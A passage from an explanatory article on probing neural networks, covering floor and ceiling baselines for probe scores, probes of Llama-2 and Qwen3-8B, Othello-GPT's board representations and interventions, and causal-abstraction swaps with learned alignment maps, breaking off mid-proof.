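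Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to predict μ from the estimates and the logarithms of the sampling variances. To weight the studies well, a network has to infer τ² from how widely their estimates scatter. Garg probed for τ² and for log S₁, which combines τ² with the sampling variances, and used separate data to choose the probes from a fixed set of linear models, MLPs and gradient-boosted decision trees.

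### Floor, ceiling and share recovered

The scores are values of R², the share of a variable's variance that a prediction explains. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. Garg compares each probe score with two others:

- The floor is the best R² that any predictor can reach from a restricted part of the input, in this case the 32 sampling variances.
- The ceiling is the best R² that any predictor can reach from the full input, which also includes the 32 estimates.

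The share recovered shows where the probe falls between them:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted input allows, and a share of 1 means it extracts all the relevant information in the data. Because Garg generated the data, numerical integration gives both the floor and the ceiling. For the floor, the best prediction of log S₁ averages over all possible values of τ². For the ceiling, it gives more weight to values that better fit the reported estimates.

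The share has the same weakness as subtraction. In the binary-number example, with usable information in place of R², the floor is 2 bits, the ceiling is 3 and the hidden state's score is 1, so U is −1. Garg therefore defines a conditional version, which scores a probe given both the restricted input and the hidden state. In this example, the conditional share is 1. With ideal predictors, the plain share can understate but never overstate what the hidden state adds to the restricted input. In the meta-analysis, the two versions differ by at most 0.02.

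### A lower score on noisier data

Garg then changed the data. In the original examples, sampling variance typically made up 31% of a study's total variance. In the new ones, the studies were smaller and noisier, and the figure was 71%. The largest network's mean squared error rose twelvefold, and its probe scores fell by more than a third:

| Variable | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share recovered |
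|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log S₁ | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| log S₁ | Noisier | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| τ² | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Noisier | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

On the noisier data, the share of the available information that the network recovered did not fall for either variable. The raw scores alone could be misread as showing that the network no longer tracked τ², but the ceilings show that much of the information was no longer in the data. No method could predict log S₁ from the noisier data with an R² above 0.47, so no network could have scored 0.64.

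The gap between floor and ceiling can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises if the variable depends less on the hidden quantity. For example, if sampling variance is much larger than τ², the weights are close to 1/σᵢ² and the network can compute them without inferring τ². The ceiling falls if the data contain less information about the hidden quantity. A study's information about τ² is roughly proportional to 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)², so doubling its total variance cuts that information to a quarter. Garg expected both effects, but the second accounts for most of the change, since the floor for log S₁ rose by 0.08 while the ceiling fell by 0.35.

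Conditional probing alone would have been misleading. With linear probes, the hidden state's contribution beyond the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for log S₁, as if the network represented the variable half as well. But the gap between a linear floor and a linear ceiling also fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional share stayed at 0.95.

Garg concludes that the data lost information and the representation did not degrade. That is right for the share of information a probe can extract, but the network's answers got worse by more than the noise explains. The largest network's error was 1.03 times that of an ideal estimator that knows the true τ² on the original data, and 2.08 times on the noisier data. Part of this gap may come from the estimator's knowledge of τ², but the network may also have stopped making good use of what its hidden states contained.

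### Who inferred the variation between studies

The share could stay steady even if the network never inferred τ². If a layer only copied the 32 estimates and their sampling variances, a strong enough probe could infer τ² from the copy and would reach the ceiling on both kinds of data, for a share of 1 each time. Its raw score would fall with the ceiling, as the real probe's did. Garg's probes include an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which could do at least some of this inference.

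The linear probes that Garg used for the comparison with conditional probing provide better evidence. On the largest network's last layer, they predicted τ² with an R² of 0.64 on the original data and 0.34 on the noisier data, matching the performance of the full set of probes. A linear probe on the raw input would have an R² of exactly 0. Each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the value of τ², so no weighted sum of the estimates tends to rise or fall with τ². The sampling variances don't help either, because they are independent of τ². Predicting τ² requires measuring how far the estimates scatter, for example by squaring their deviations, which a linear probe cannot do.

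The network must therefore have carried out that nonlinear step. This may not be entirely due to training, because even layers with random weights transform their inputs nonlinearly and may produce something like squares by accident. But the gap between 0 and 0.64 is better evidence of whether the network or the probe did the computing than the share of 0.84 is. The input-only baseline used for that gap restricts the family of probes but gives them the whole input, whereas Garg's floor allows any predictor but gives it only part of the input.

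Carries offer no such gap, because linear probes can compute them from the input.

### Ceilings that researchers have to estimate

Outside simulations, nobody knows the exact ceiling, so researchers estimate it by training predictors on the full input. A weak predictor gives too low a ceiling, which makes the share too high. In Garg's data, the best linear predictor of log S₁ reached 0.63, while the true ceiling was 0.82. With 0.63 as the ceiling, the linear probe's score of 0.60 gives a share of 0.95, compared with 0.78 in the main analysis.

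Garg gave the predictors the raw numbers and summaries of the input, including the DerSimonian–Laird estimate, a standard statistical formula for τ². Without the summaries, even the linear ceiling for τ² would have been 0, the same as the floor, and the share would have had no meaning. With the summaries and the full set of predictors, the estimated limits came close to the exact ones, but most variables have no textbook formula to supply.

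### Who chooses the restricted input

The floor depends on what researchers count as easy. In Garg's application to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, that choice follows from how laboratories collect the data. The measurements vary partly because cells differ and partly because of technical noise, which shrinks as the laboratory sequences a cell more deeply. Garg probed for a quantity that combines both sources of variation, much as log S₁ combines τ² with sampling variance, and used sequencing depth as the restricted input.

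| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Blood cells, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

scGPT's raw score is much higher on the first dataset than on the second. However, sequencing depth alone explains 60% of the variance in the first and only 13% in the second. scGPT explains almost the same share of the remaining variance in both.

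In other cases, there is no natural line between what the restricted input should include and what it should leave out. Garg also probed a network that had learned to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule, to test whether its hidden states revealed each level separately. The restricted input might include only the molecule's atoms and charge, or also its rough shape, its electrical polarity and several other properties. Garg tried four versions, each adding to the one before. From the smallest version to the largest, the floor for one energy level rose from 0.46 to 0.50, and the share recovered fell from 0.86 to 0.82. The choice hardly mattered here, but in the board game Othello it determines whether some probes beat the floor at all.

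Garg recommends that researchers state the restricted input before they see any probe scores, and report several versions if no single one is obvious. This prevents them from picking a baseline that makes the result look better. It doesn't settle which baseline is right for an algorithmic variable, where adding more to the restricted input eventually includes everything that determines the answer.

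### Places, true statements and users

Garg also calculated floors for well-known probing results on Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023. For place names, the restricted input was a count of short letter sequences. For statements and conversations, it included word counts as well. In the table, scores for coordinates are R² and the others are accuracies. Where two published scores are given, the second is for a larger model.

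| What the probe predicts | Text-only floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| Whether a Spanish–English translation is true, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| A user's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
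| A user's education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| A user's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The spelling of a place's name is surprisingly informative about where the place is, but the probes for the world and the US do much better than spelling alone. In the New York data, many names contain a borough or a street number, and a classifier that sees only letters does about as well as a probe on the larger model and better than a probe on the smaller one.

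The results on truth depend on how researchers split the data. Among statements that one number is larger than another, word and letter counts alone identify the true ones with 99% accuracy, so training and testing a probe on such statements shows little. On translations, the same counts give an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the published probes carry over almost perfectly.

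A simple text classifier matches the user probes on every attribute, which makes them look the weakest. The conversations were written by language models told to play users of a given age or gender, so the text contained the answer by design. Garg notes that the scores therefore can't be used to tell whether Llama-2 models its users. Some of the cues came from the writing style of the model that played the user. When a classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its score fell to between 76% and 90%.

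A text-only floor is more convincing for places and translations than for a carry. Nobody can work out a city's coordinates from its name without knowing some geography, and a probe sees too few names in training to learn much. A score well above the floor must therefore draw on what the language model learned. For the same reason, Garg could not estimate a ceiling by training on the text, and set it to 1. This ceiling makes the shares too low, but the floor makes them too high, because a stronger text classifier would raise it. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate.

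### Before and after written reasoning

A text baseline can also become unfair when the network has processed more text than the baseline. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B, an open language model, would decide to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The probes used hidden states from before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. Mendi and Bent compared them with a classifier that used only the prompt's word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily. The scores again measure how well each method ranks the cases, and guessing scores 0.5.

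In the main test, which used conversations shortened to three lines, the probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning and the word-count baseline scored 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. Mendi and Bent infer from this that the model had not yet decided, at least not in a way that went beyond cues in the prompt. On full conversations, they found a modest signal beyond the text even before the reasoning.

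After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent take the rise as evidence that the decision forms while the model reasons. But by then the model's context included its own reasoning, and the last lines may have stated the decision. The baseline was still given only the prompt. Mendi and Bent raise this problem for another of their probes, which predicts the model's stated reason for speaking, but it applies equally here. Scores taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 and rose only at the end, which would happen whether the model decided late or wrote its conclusion last. Word counts that included the reasoning up to each point would help distinguish these two explanations.

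Their other comparison is fairer. They fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning first, so that the probe and the baseline both depended on the prompt alone. The probe scored 0.997 and the word-count baseline 0.621. Since the prompt fully determines this version's decision, a strong enough text classifier could also have scored close to 1. But a linear probe could read the decision from the hidden state, while a linear classifier could not get it from word counts, so the network had already done most of the computation by that point.

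## Board squares in Othello

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet probes can recover the entire board from its hidden states. The first accurate probes were MLPs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probes, rather than the model, may have computed the board. Othello is well suited to testing this because part of the board can be computed from the moves by simple addition, while the rest requires working through the game.

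### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 8×8 squares. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

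Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, F3, E3, without colours, rules or a picture of the board. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games outside its training data, so recall of known games cannot explain the result.

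### Which part of the board needs computing

Whether a square is occupied is easy to determine. Players can use each square only once and discs stay where they are, so outside the centre

occupied(s) = number of times square s appears in the list of moves

which is always 0 or 1. Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the moves. A linear probe can therefore compute it from a copy of the list.

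Colour is harder, because a disc can flip many times. In the example below, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4.

| Move | Player | Discs flipped | Colour of E4 | Colour of F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | White | Empty |
| F4 | Black | E4 | Black | Black |
| F3 | White | E4 | White | Black |
| E3 | Black | E4 | Black | Black |
| F5 | White | E5 and F4 | Black | White |

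E4 changes colour three times without appearing in the list. F4 appears once, as a move by Black, and ends up white. Working out that F5 flips two discs requires knowing the current colours of E5, F4 and the discs beyond them. Those colours depend on all the earlier flips.

Once the flips are known, the rest is addition. Count a black disc as +1 and a white one as −1. Each flip by Black then adds 2, and each flip by White subtracts 2:

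colour = first colour + 2 × (flips by Black) − 2 × (flips by White)

For E4 this gives −1 + 4 − 2 = +1, which is black. A linear probe could do this sum if the hidden state held the number of times each player had flipped the disc. Counting those flips from the moves takes many nonlinear steps, because whether a disc flips depends on the combination of discs along a line.

### Probes for black and white

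Li and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes to label each square black, white or empty. They did the same on an untrained network with the same architecture. The table gives error rates:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | MLP, untrained | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 21.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 20.5% | 25.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 20.4% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
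| 4 | 28.0% | 20.6% | 25.8% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 28.3% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 28.5% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 26.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 4.6% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour at random would be wrong half as often, or 26.5% of the time. The error rates for probes on the untrained network are all within three percentage points of that, so these probes seem to have learned which squares were occupied but almost nothing about colour.

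The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Even at its best layer, it got the colour of only about 61% of occupied squares right, assuming it identified all of them as occupied. The MLP probe's error fell to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly, and they describe the comparison between trained and untrained networks as key.

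### What an untrained network can rule out

An untrained network has random weights, so it cannot have learned Othello. If a probe does equally well on such a network, its score is no evidence of anything the trained network learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how much this baseline can matter. (They credit Conneau and colleagues with using it earlier that year.)

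They probed recurrent networks for parts of speech and for a finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels, using an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on the finer labels. With 1% of the sentences, the gap was much wider. At the first recurrent layer, the untrained network scored 74.5% on parts of speech and the best trained one scored 94.8%. Giving each word its most common tag would have scored 81.8%.

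Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough data, the probe had recognized the neighbouring words in the hidden state and memorized which tags went with them. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained network, so easier access to the words could not explain why tagging was more accurate with trained networks.

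Othello-GPT lacks such a check, and the worry is more serious there. An MLP probe may fail on an untrained network because it cannot extract the moves it needs, even if it could compute the flips. The accuracies suggest that this happened. As described below, Garg found that knowing who placed each disc is enough to label 80% of squares correctly, without simulating any flips. The MLP probe on the untrained network reached only about 74%, so it probably could not extract even who placed each disc.

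Training makes this information easier to extract. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's. A layer with such heads can give a probe each player's moves separately without computing any flips. The difference between 26% and 1.7% could therefore come partly from information that is easier for the probe to use. Researchers could measure this by probing both networks for who played each square, or for the square played a given number of moves ago.

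The fall in the MLP probe's error across layers is some evidence against this explanation. After the first layer's attention step, a linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, so the moves were already represented there. If the MLP probe were computing the board from those moves, it should have done nearly as well at layer 1 as at layer 7. But later layers could have made the order of the moves easier to decode, so the fall in error does not establish whether the model or the probe computed the flips.

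### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. In the example above, D5 stays white throughout, but its label alternates between "mine" on White's turn and "yours" on Black's.

With these labels, a linear probe was enough. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and compared the two sets of labels at each layer. Converted to error rates, their results are:

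| Layer | Linear probe, black or white | Linear probe, mine or yours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 24.6% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 25.1% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 25.1% | 0.5% |

Nanda and colleagues got almost the same figures from the original model, with accuracy up to 99.6%. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also found that linear probes improved with depth in a model they had retrained.

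The two sets of labels contain the same information, provided one knows whose turn it is:

| Turn | Disc | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is. If the hidden state stores these two as separate entries, a linear probe cannot combine them to get the colour. As in the two-bit example, when all four cases are equally common, the usual training loss leads the probe to ignore both entries, so it should do little better than chance on occupied squares. That predicts an error of about 26.5%, close to the 24% to 25% that Hazineh and colleagues measured.

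An MLP probe can do the conversion with a few hidden units per square. So the suspicion about the original MLP probes was partly right, because they probably did compute something. But they could have reached their high scores by combining "mine or yours" with whose turn it was, without simulating any flips.

The choice of labels makes sense in hindsight because, as Hazineh and colleagues point out, legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that uses these labels can apply one rule on every turn, whereas one that stored absolute colours would need to swap them each time. The hidden states had looked nonlinear only because researchers probed for black and white, and Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

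### How much a linear probe could still do

Relabelling greatly weakens the suspicion that the probe simulates the game. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum per label, so it can't work out the flips, which takes many nonlinear steps that build on one another. If such a probe gets more than 99% of squares right, the network must have done most of that work.

The probe may still have done the last step. Using the formula given earlier, it could compute the board by adding up flips that the network had computed separately but never combined. Nanda and colleagues did find that a linear probe could identify the discs flipped by the latest move. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed flips and false alarms, rose from 0.75 at the first layer they list to 0.97 near the end of the network.

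A linear probe could also use rough cues. For example, a disc surrounded by the opponent's recent moves is more likely to have flipped than one far from recent play. If the two players' moves are available separately, a weighted sum can count such cues without working out any individual flip.

An untrained-network baseline for the new labels would help measure this, but the published one is hard to use. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network is 34% to 37% accurate. Always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time, so the probe or its training must have some problem, and the low accuracy is not just due to a lack of information in the network.

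The original MLP results provide indirect evidence instead. The MLP probe could convert "mine or yours" into colour on the trained network. If random weights had also made "mine or yours" linearly readable, the probe should have managed the same conversion on the untrained network. It did little better than guessing there, so training very likely made the board readable.

### A floor without flips

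Garg estimated floors for Othello to find out how much of the board is predictable without any flips. The restricted input comes in three versions, each adding to the one before:

- The smallest version has the move number and the square's position on the board.
- The middle version adds whether the square was one of the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
- The largest version adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

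The largest version describes the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these features, and reports the following accuracies, using the original model for the probes:

| Labels | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

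The linear colour probe does worse than a classifier that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network computes them. The hidden states may still contain the flips, because the same probe reaches 0.99 with different labels and no other change. A probe can score below that classifier either because the hidden state lacks the information or because the probe cannot extract it in the form the labels require.

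The choice of restricted input matters for the MLP colour probe, which recovers 72% of the possible improvement over the smallest input but only 45% over the largest. For a linear probe on "mine or yours", the figure falls only from 96% to 92%.

Garg also gave linear probes both the placement features and the hidden state. With black and white as the labels, adding the hidden state lowered accuracy by 0.001. With "mine or yours", it raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99. The hidden state therefore gives a linear probe almost all the information that the flips add, but only when the labels depend on whose turn it is.

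Garg's scores for colour are lower than those of Li and colleagues, whose linear probes reached almost 0.80 and whose MLP probes reached 0.98. In an appendix, Garg explains that the new probes had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats the scores as lower bounds. The smaller training set is a good explanation for the MLP probe's lower score, because that probe has to learn the conversion from "mine or yours" to colour for every square. A linear probe on the relative labels does not need this conversion, and it reached 0.99 with the same amount of data.

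A shortage of data explains the linear colour probe's result less well, because Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to train on and also report only about 75% for linear probes of colour. The original figure of nearly 80% may be higher partly because of how Li and colleagues chose or divided their positions. They split individual positions at random between training and validation, whereas Garg kept all positions from the same game together. Even the higher figure does not exceed Garg's floor, so the difference does not affect the conclusion.

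The floor could be higher, because its features describe one square at a time and the classifier cannot take account of discs placed nearby. Garg acknowledges that a version that guessed flips from rough cues would do better. The most direct comparison would be to train the same linear probe on the full ordered list of moves, labelled by player. Results from very small models give some idea of how well rough cues can work.

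### A readable board after one layer

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes for "mine or yours" were about as accurate on one-layer models as on the first layer of deeper ones. On the first layer of the eight-layer model, their accuracy was 90.8%.

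A single layer combines information from all earlier moves at once and then applies one round of nonlinear processing, so it cannot simulate dozens of moves one after another. Its hidden states must therefore get most squares right by approximation, perhaps based on who has played near a square and how recently. A network can reach 91% accuracy this way without simulating the game, even though always answering "empty" scores only 47% and Garg's floor is 10 points lower.

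The better evidence that the eight-layer model computes flips is that the probe's error falls from 9.2% at layer 1 to 0.5% at layer 6. Rough cues become a less likely explanation as the error approaches zero. The probe is linear at every layer, so the improvement can't come from the probe doing more nonlinear computation.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested whether the models use the board state that a linear probe can read. They altered a hidden state so that the probe would read a different position, and checked whether the model's predictions came to resemble those for that position. The alteration did not have this effect in the one-layer model. In the eight-layer model, it worked in the middle layers and early in the game, but not in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its highest accuracy.

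The change may have failed in the one-layer model partly because too little of the network remained after it. The hidden state goes almost straight from the only layer to the output, with no later layer to compute which moves are legal on the altered board. The failure therefore shows that the board encoded at that point does not drive the prediction, but it does not show why. In a model with four layers and one attention head, the same change had a similar effect to the one in the eight-layer model.

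### Changing a disc inside the model

Li and colleagues were the first to intervene on Othello-GPT. They wanted to change one disc in the hidden states, without changing the list of moves, and see whether the model would predict the moves legal on the new board.

In the first position of the worked example, Black has just played F4, and White can legally play D3, F3 or F5. If E4 were white instead of black, F3 would no longer trap a black disc, while C4, E6 and G4 would become legal. A successful intervention on E4 should therefore make the model drop F3, add those three moves and keep D3 and F5. No legal game produces the altered board after one move, because playing F4 always flips E4 to black.

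To make the change, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state h step by step until their MLP probe read the new colour:

h′ = h − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the new board)

The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers changed the hidden state only at the latest move, starting in the middle of the network. They had to repeat the change at every later layer because the next layer could undo it. In one example, the layer after the first change restored the disc's original colour, and the model stopped restoring it only after further changes.

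They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the new board, and counted illegal predictions and missing legal moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an intervention to 0.12 with one on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach.

The impossible positions are particularly useful for deciding what the hidden states contain. If the hidden states held only a record of the moves, and the probe and the later layers each computed the board from it, the intervention would have to alter that record so that the later layers derived the new board. No legal sequence of moves leads to an impossible board, so it is hard to see what the altered record would contain. If the model instead stores the squares separately, changing one of them is straightforward.

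An MLP probe's gradient still leaves some freedom, because the direction of the change differs from position to position. Nanda and colleagues removed that freedom by adding a fixed vector at every layer:

h′ = h + α × d

Here d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. The results were about as good:

| Change to one square | No intervention | MLP probe's gradient | Linear probe's direction |
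|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 errors | 0.10 errors |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 errors | 0.02 errors |

The later layers respond to the change in line with the rules of Othello, so the model uses information along these directions when it chooses moves. A probe score can't show this, and it would be difficult to explain if only the probe computed the board. Both papers compare their interventions with making no change, though, and not with equally large changes in random directions, the comparison Dalton made for carries. Random changes would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves, but they would show how much of the original error comes from predictions that are easy to disrupt.

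Nanda and colleagues also picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the model's activations. The average number of errors, measured against the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore uses at least some of the information about flips, although the intervention worked less well than directly editing the square.

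Interventions on the board can succeed even if the model does not always need it. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got the whole board right with the first layer at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From around move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the board right. This became more common towards the end of the game, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet interventions after move 30 cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model combines several methods, or that early layers make a quick prediction that later layers refine using the board.

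### Newer tests of the board

Two studies from 2026 provide further evidence about what these directions represent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the separate directions for 64 squares and three labels share a common structure. Their probe first converts the hidden state into a small table B and then scores each combination of square and label:

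score(s, c) = r_s · B f_c

where r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c one for its label. One version needed only 52 numbers for each square's vector and 2 for each label's. It had 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probe, and reached the same 99% accuracy at layer 7.

Once trained, this probe is still linear in the hidden state, so an ordinary linear probe could compute anything it can. It is more constrained than an ordinary probe because all 64 squares share the table's 104 entries. Its success therefore suggests that the network encodes the squares consistently, and makes a separate shortcut for each square less likely.

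Lee and colleagues also used both kinds of probe to edit the board, and the number of errors fell almost to zero even when they changed several squares at once. They tried every combination of ten strengths per change on each test position, which gives an intervention more chances to succeed than one fixed strength would. But changes to different squares can be added together, which fits the idea that the model stores the squares as separate parts of one board.

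Chawla and colleagues tested whether probe directions depend on the rules of the game. They trained some models on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. In the mixed model, probes trained on Othello boards could steer predictions in the variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself. A probe that computed Othello's flips from the moves would produce the wrong board in the variant, so its directions should steer predictions there poorly. The result makes more sense if the network applies each game's rules itself and stores the resulting boards in a similar format.

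Researchers have also found parts of the network that carry out flips. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes work by Lin and colleagues, who identified a neuron that activates after a move traps discs and then updates the model's representation of the board. Singh and colleagues matched neurons to explicit rules about the board and found that the neurons for trapping discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This evidence is more direct than a probe's score because it identifies a step inside the network that changes a disc's colour. It does not show that the network applies one general procedure to every flip, and the network may instead combine many narrow rules.

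Most of this evidence comes from models trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 championship games, and its board was harder to read. The MLP probe's error never fell below 9.4%, and the model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. As Cao and colleagues recount, Vafa and colleagues later found that a model trained on championship games could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The model trained on random games did not show this weakness, so the evidence for a computed board is strong for that model but does not necessarily apply to every network trained on Othello.

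## Untrained networks that pass causal tests

Interventions gave the most convincing evidence in Othello, and researchers often recommend them when a probe's score is in doubt. But many interventions first need a learned map that locates the variable in the hidden state, as in Dalton's second attempt to swap carries in Olmo-3. Like a probe, this map can compute the variable itself, and if it is flexible enough, the intervention succeeds even in a network that has learned nothing.

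### Swapping a value in an algorithm and in a network

These interventions rest on the theory of causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks as understandable procedures. Researchers run an algorithm and a network side by side, replace the same intermediate value in both, and compare their outputs. If the outputs agree after every replacement, the algorithm counts as a correct description of what the network does.

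Suppose the input is four bits, and the task is to say whether the two pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. For 1 1 0 1, the answer is "no", because the first pair matches and the second does not. An algorithm could check each pair separately and then compare the two results. A small network, adapted from one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), has four hidden units:

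h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two values, h₁ and h₂, are both zero exactly when the first pair matches. The rest of the network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄, and "no" otherwise.

A swap takes two inputs. The network runs on the base input, and the source input supplies the new value:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Hidden units | Answer |
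|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1 1 0 1 | Same | Different | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |
| Source: 0 1 1 1 | Different | Same | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Base with the source's first-pair value | Different | Different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the swap changes the first result from "same" to "different", so the answer becomes "yes". In the network, the swap copies h₁ and h₂ from the source, and the answer also becomes "yes". Neither input gives that answer on its own, so the network is not just repeating the source's answer.

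Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test swaps after which the network's output matches the proposed algorithm's. When two answers are equally common, guessing scores 50%. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the algorithm.

### Finding the variable with a learned map

In the hand-built network, two units hold the first comparison and nothing else. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that translates the hidden state into a new list of numbers, in which one block should hold the variable. To make a swap, they translate both hidden states, copy the block from source to base, and translate the result back:

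h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with its block replaced by the block from φ(h_source))

The network then continues from h′. Distributed alignment search, the method Dalton used, learns the map by running many swaps and adjusting φ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

The map is usually a rotation, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on a version of the equality task. No set of individual units in the network could serve as the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of one hidden layer revealed them. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, which a rotation could miss.

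### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, with perfect accuracy on every swap. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
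- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved something close to the second assumption for transformers, and Sutter and colleagues proved a version of it for transformers with random weights.

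For a swap at one layer, the proof builds the map as follows:

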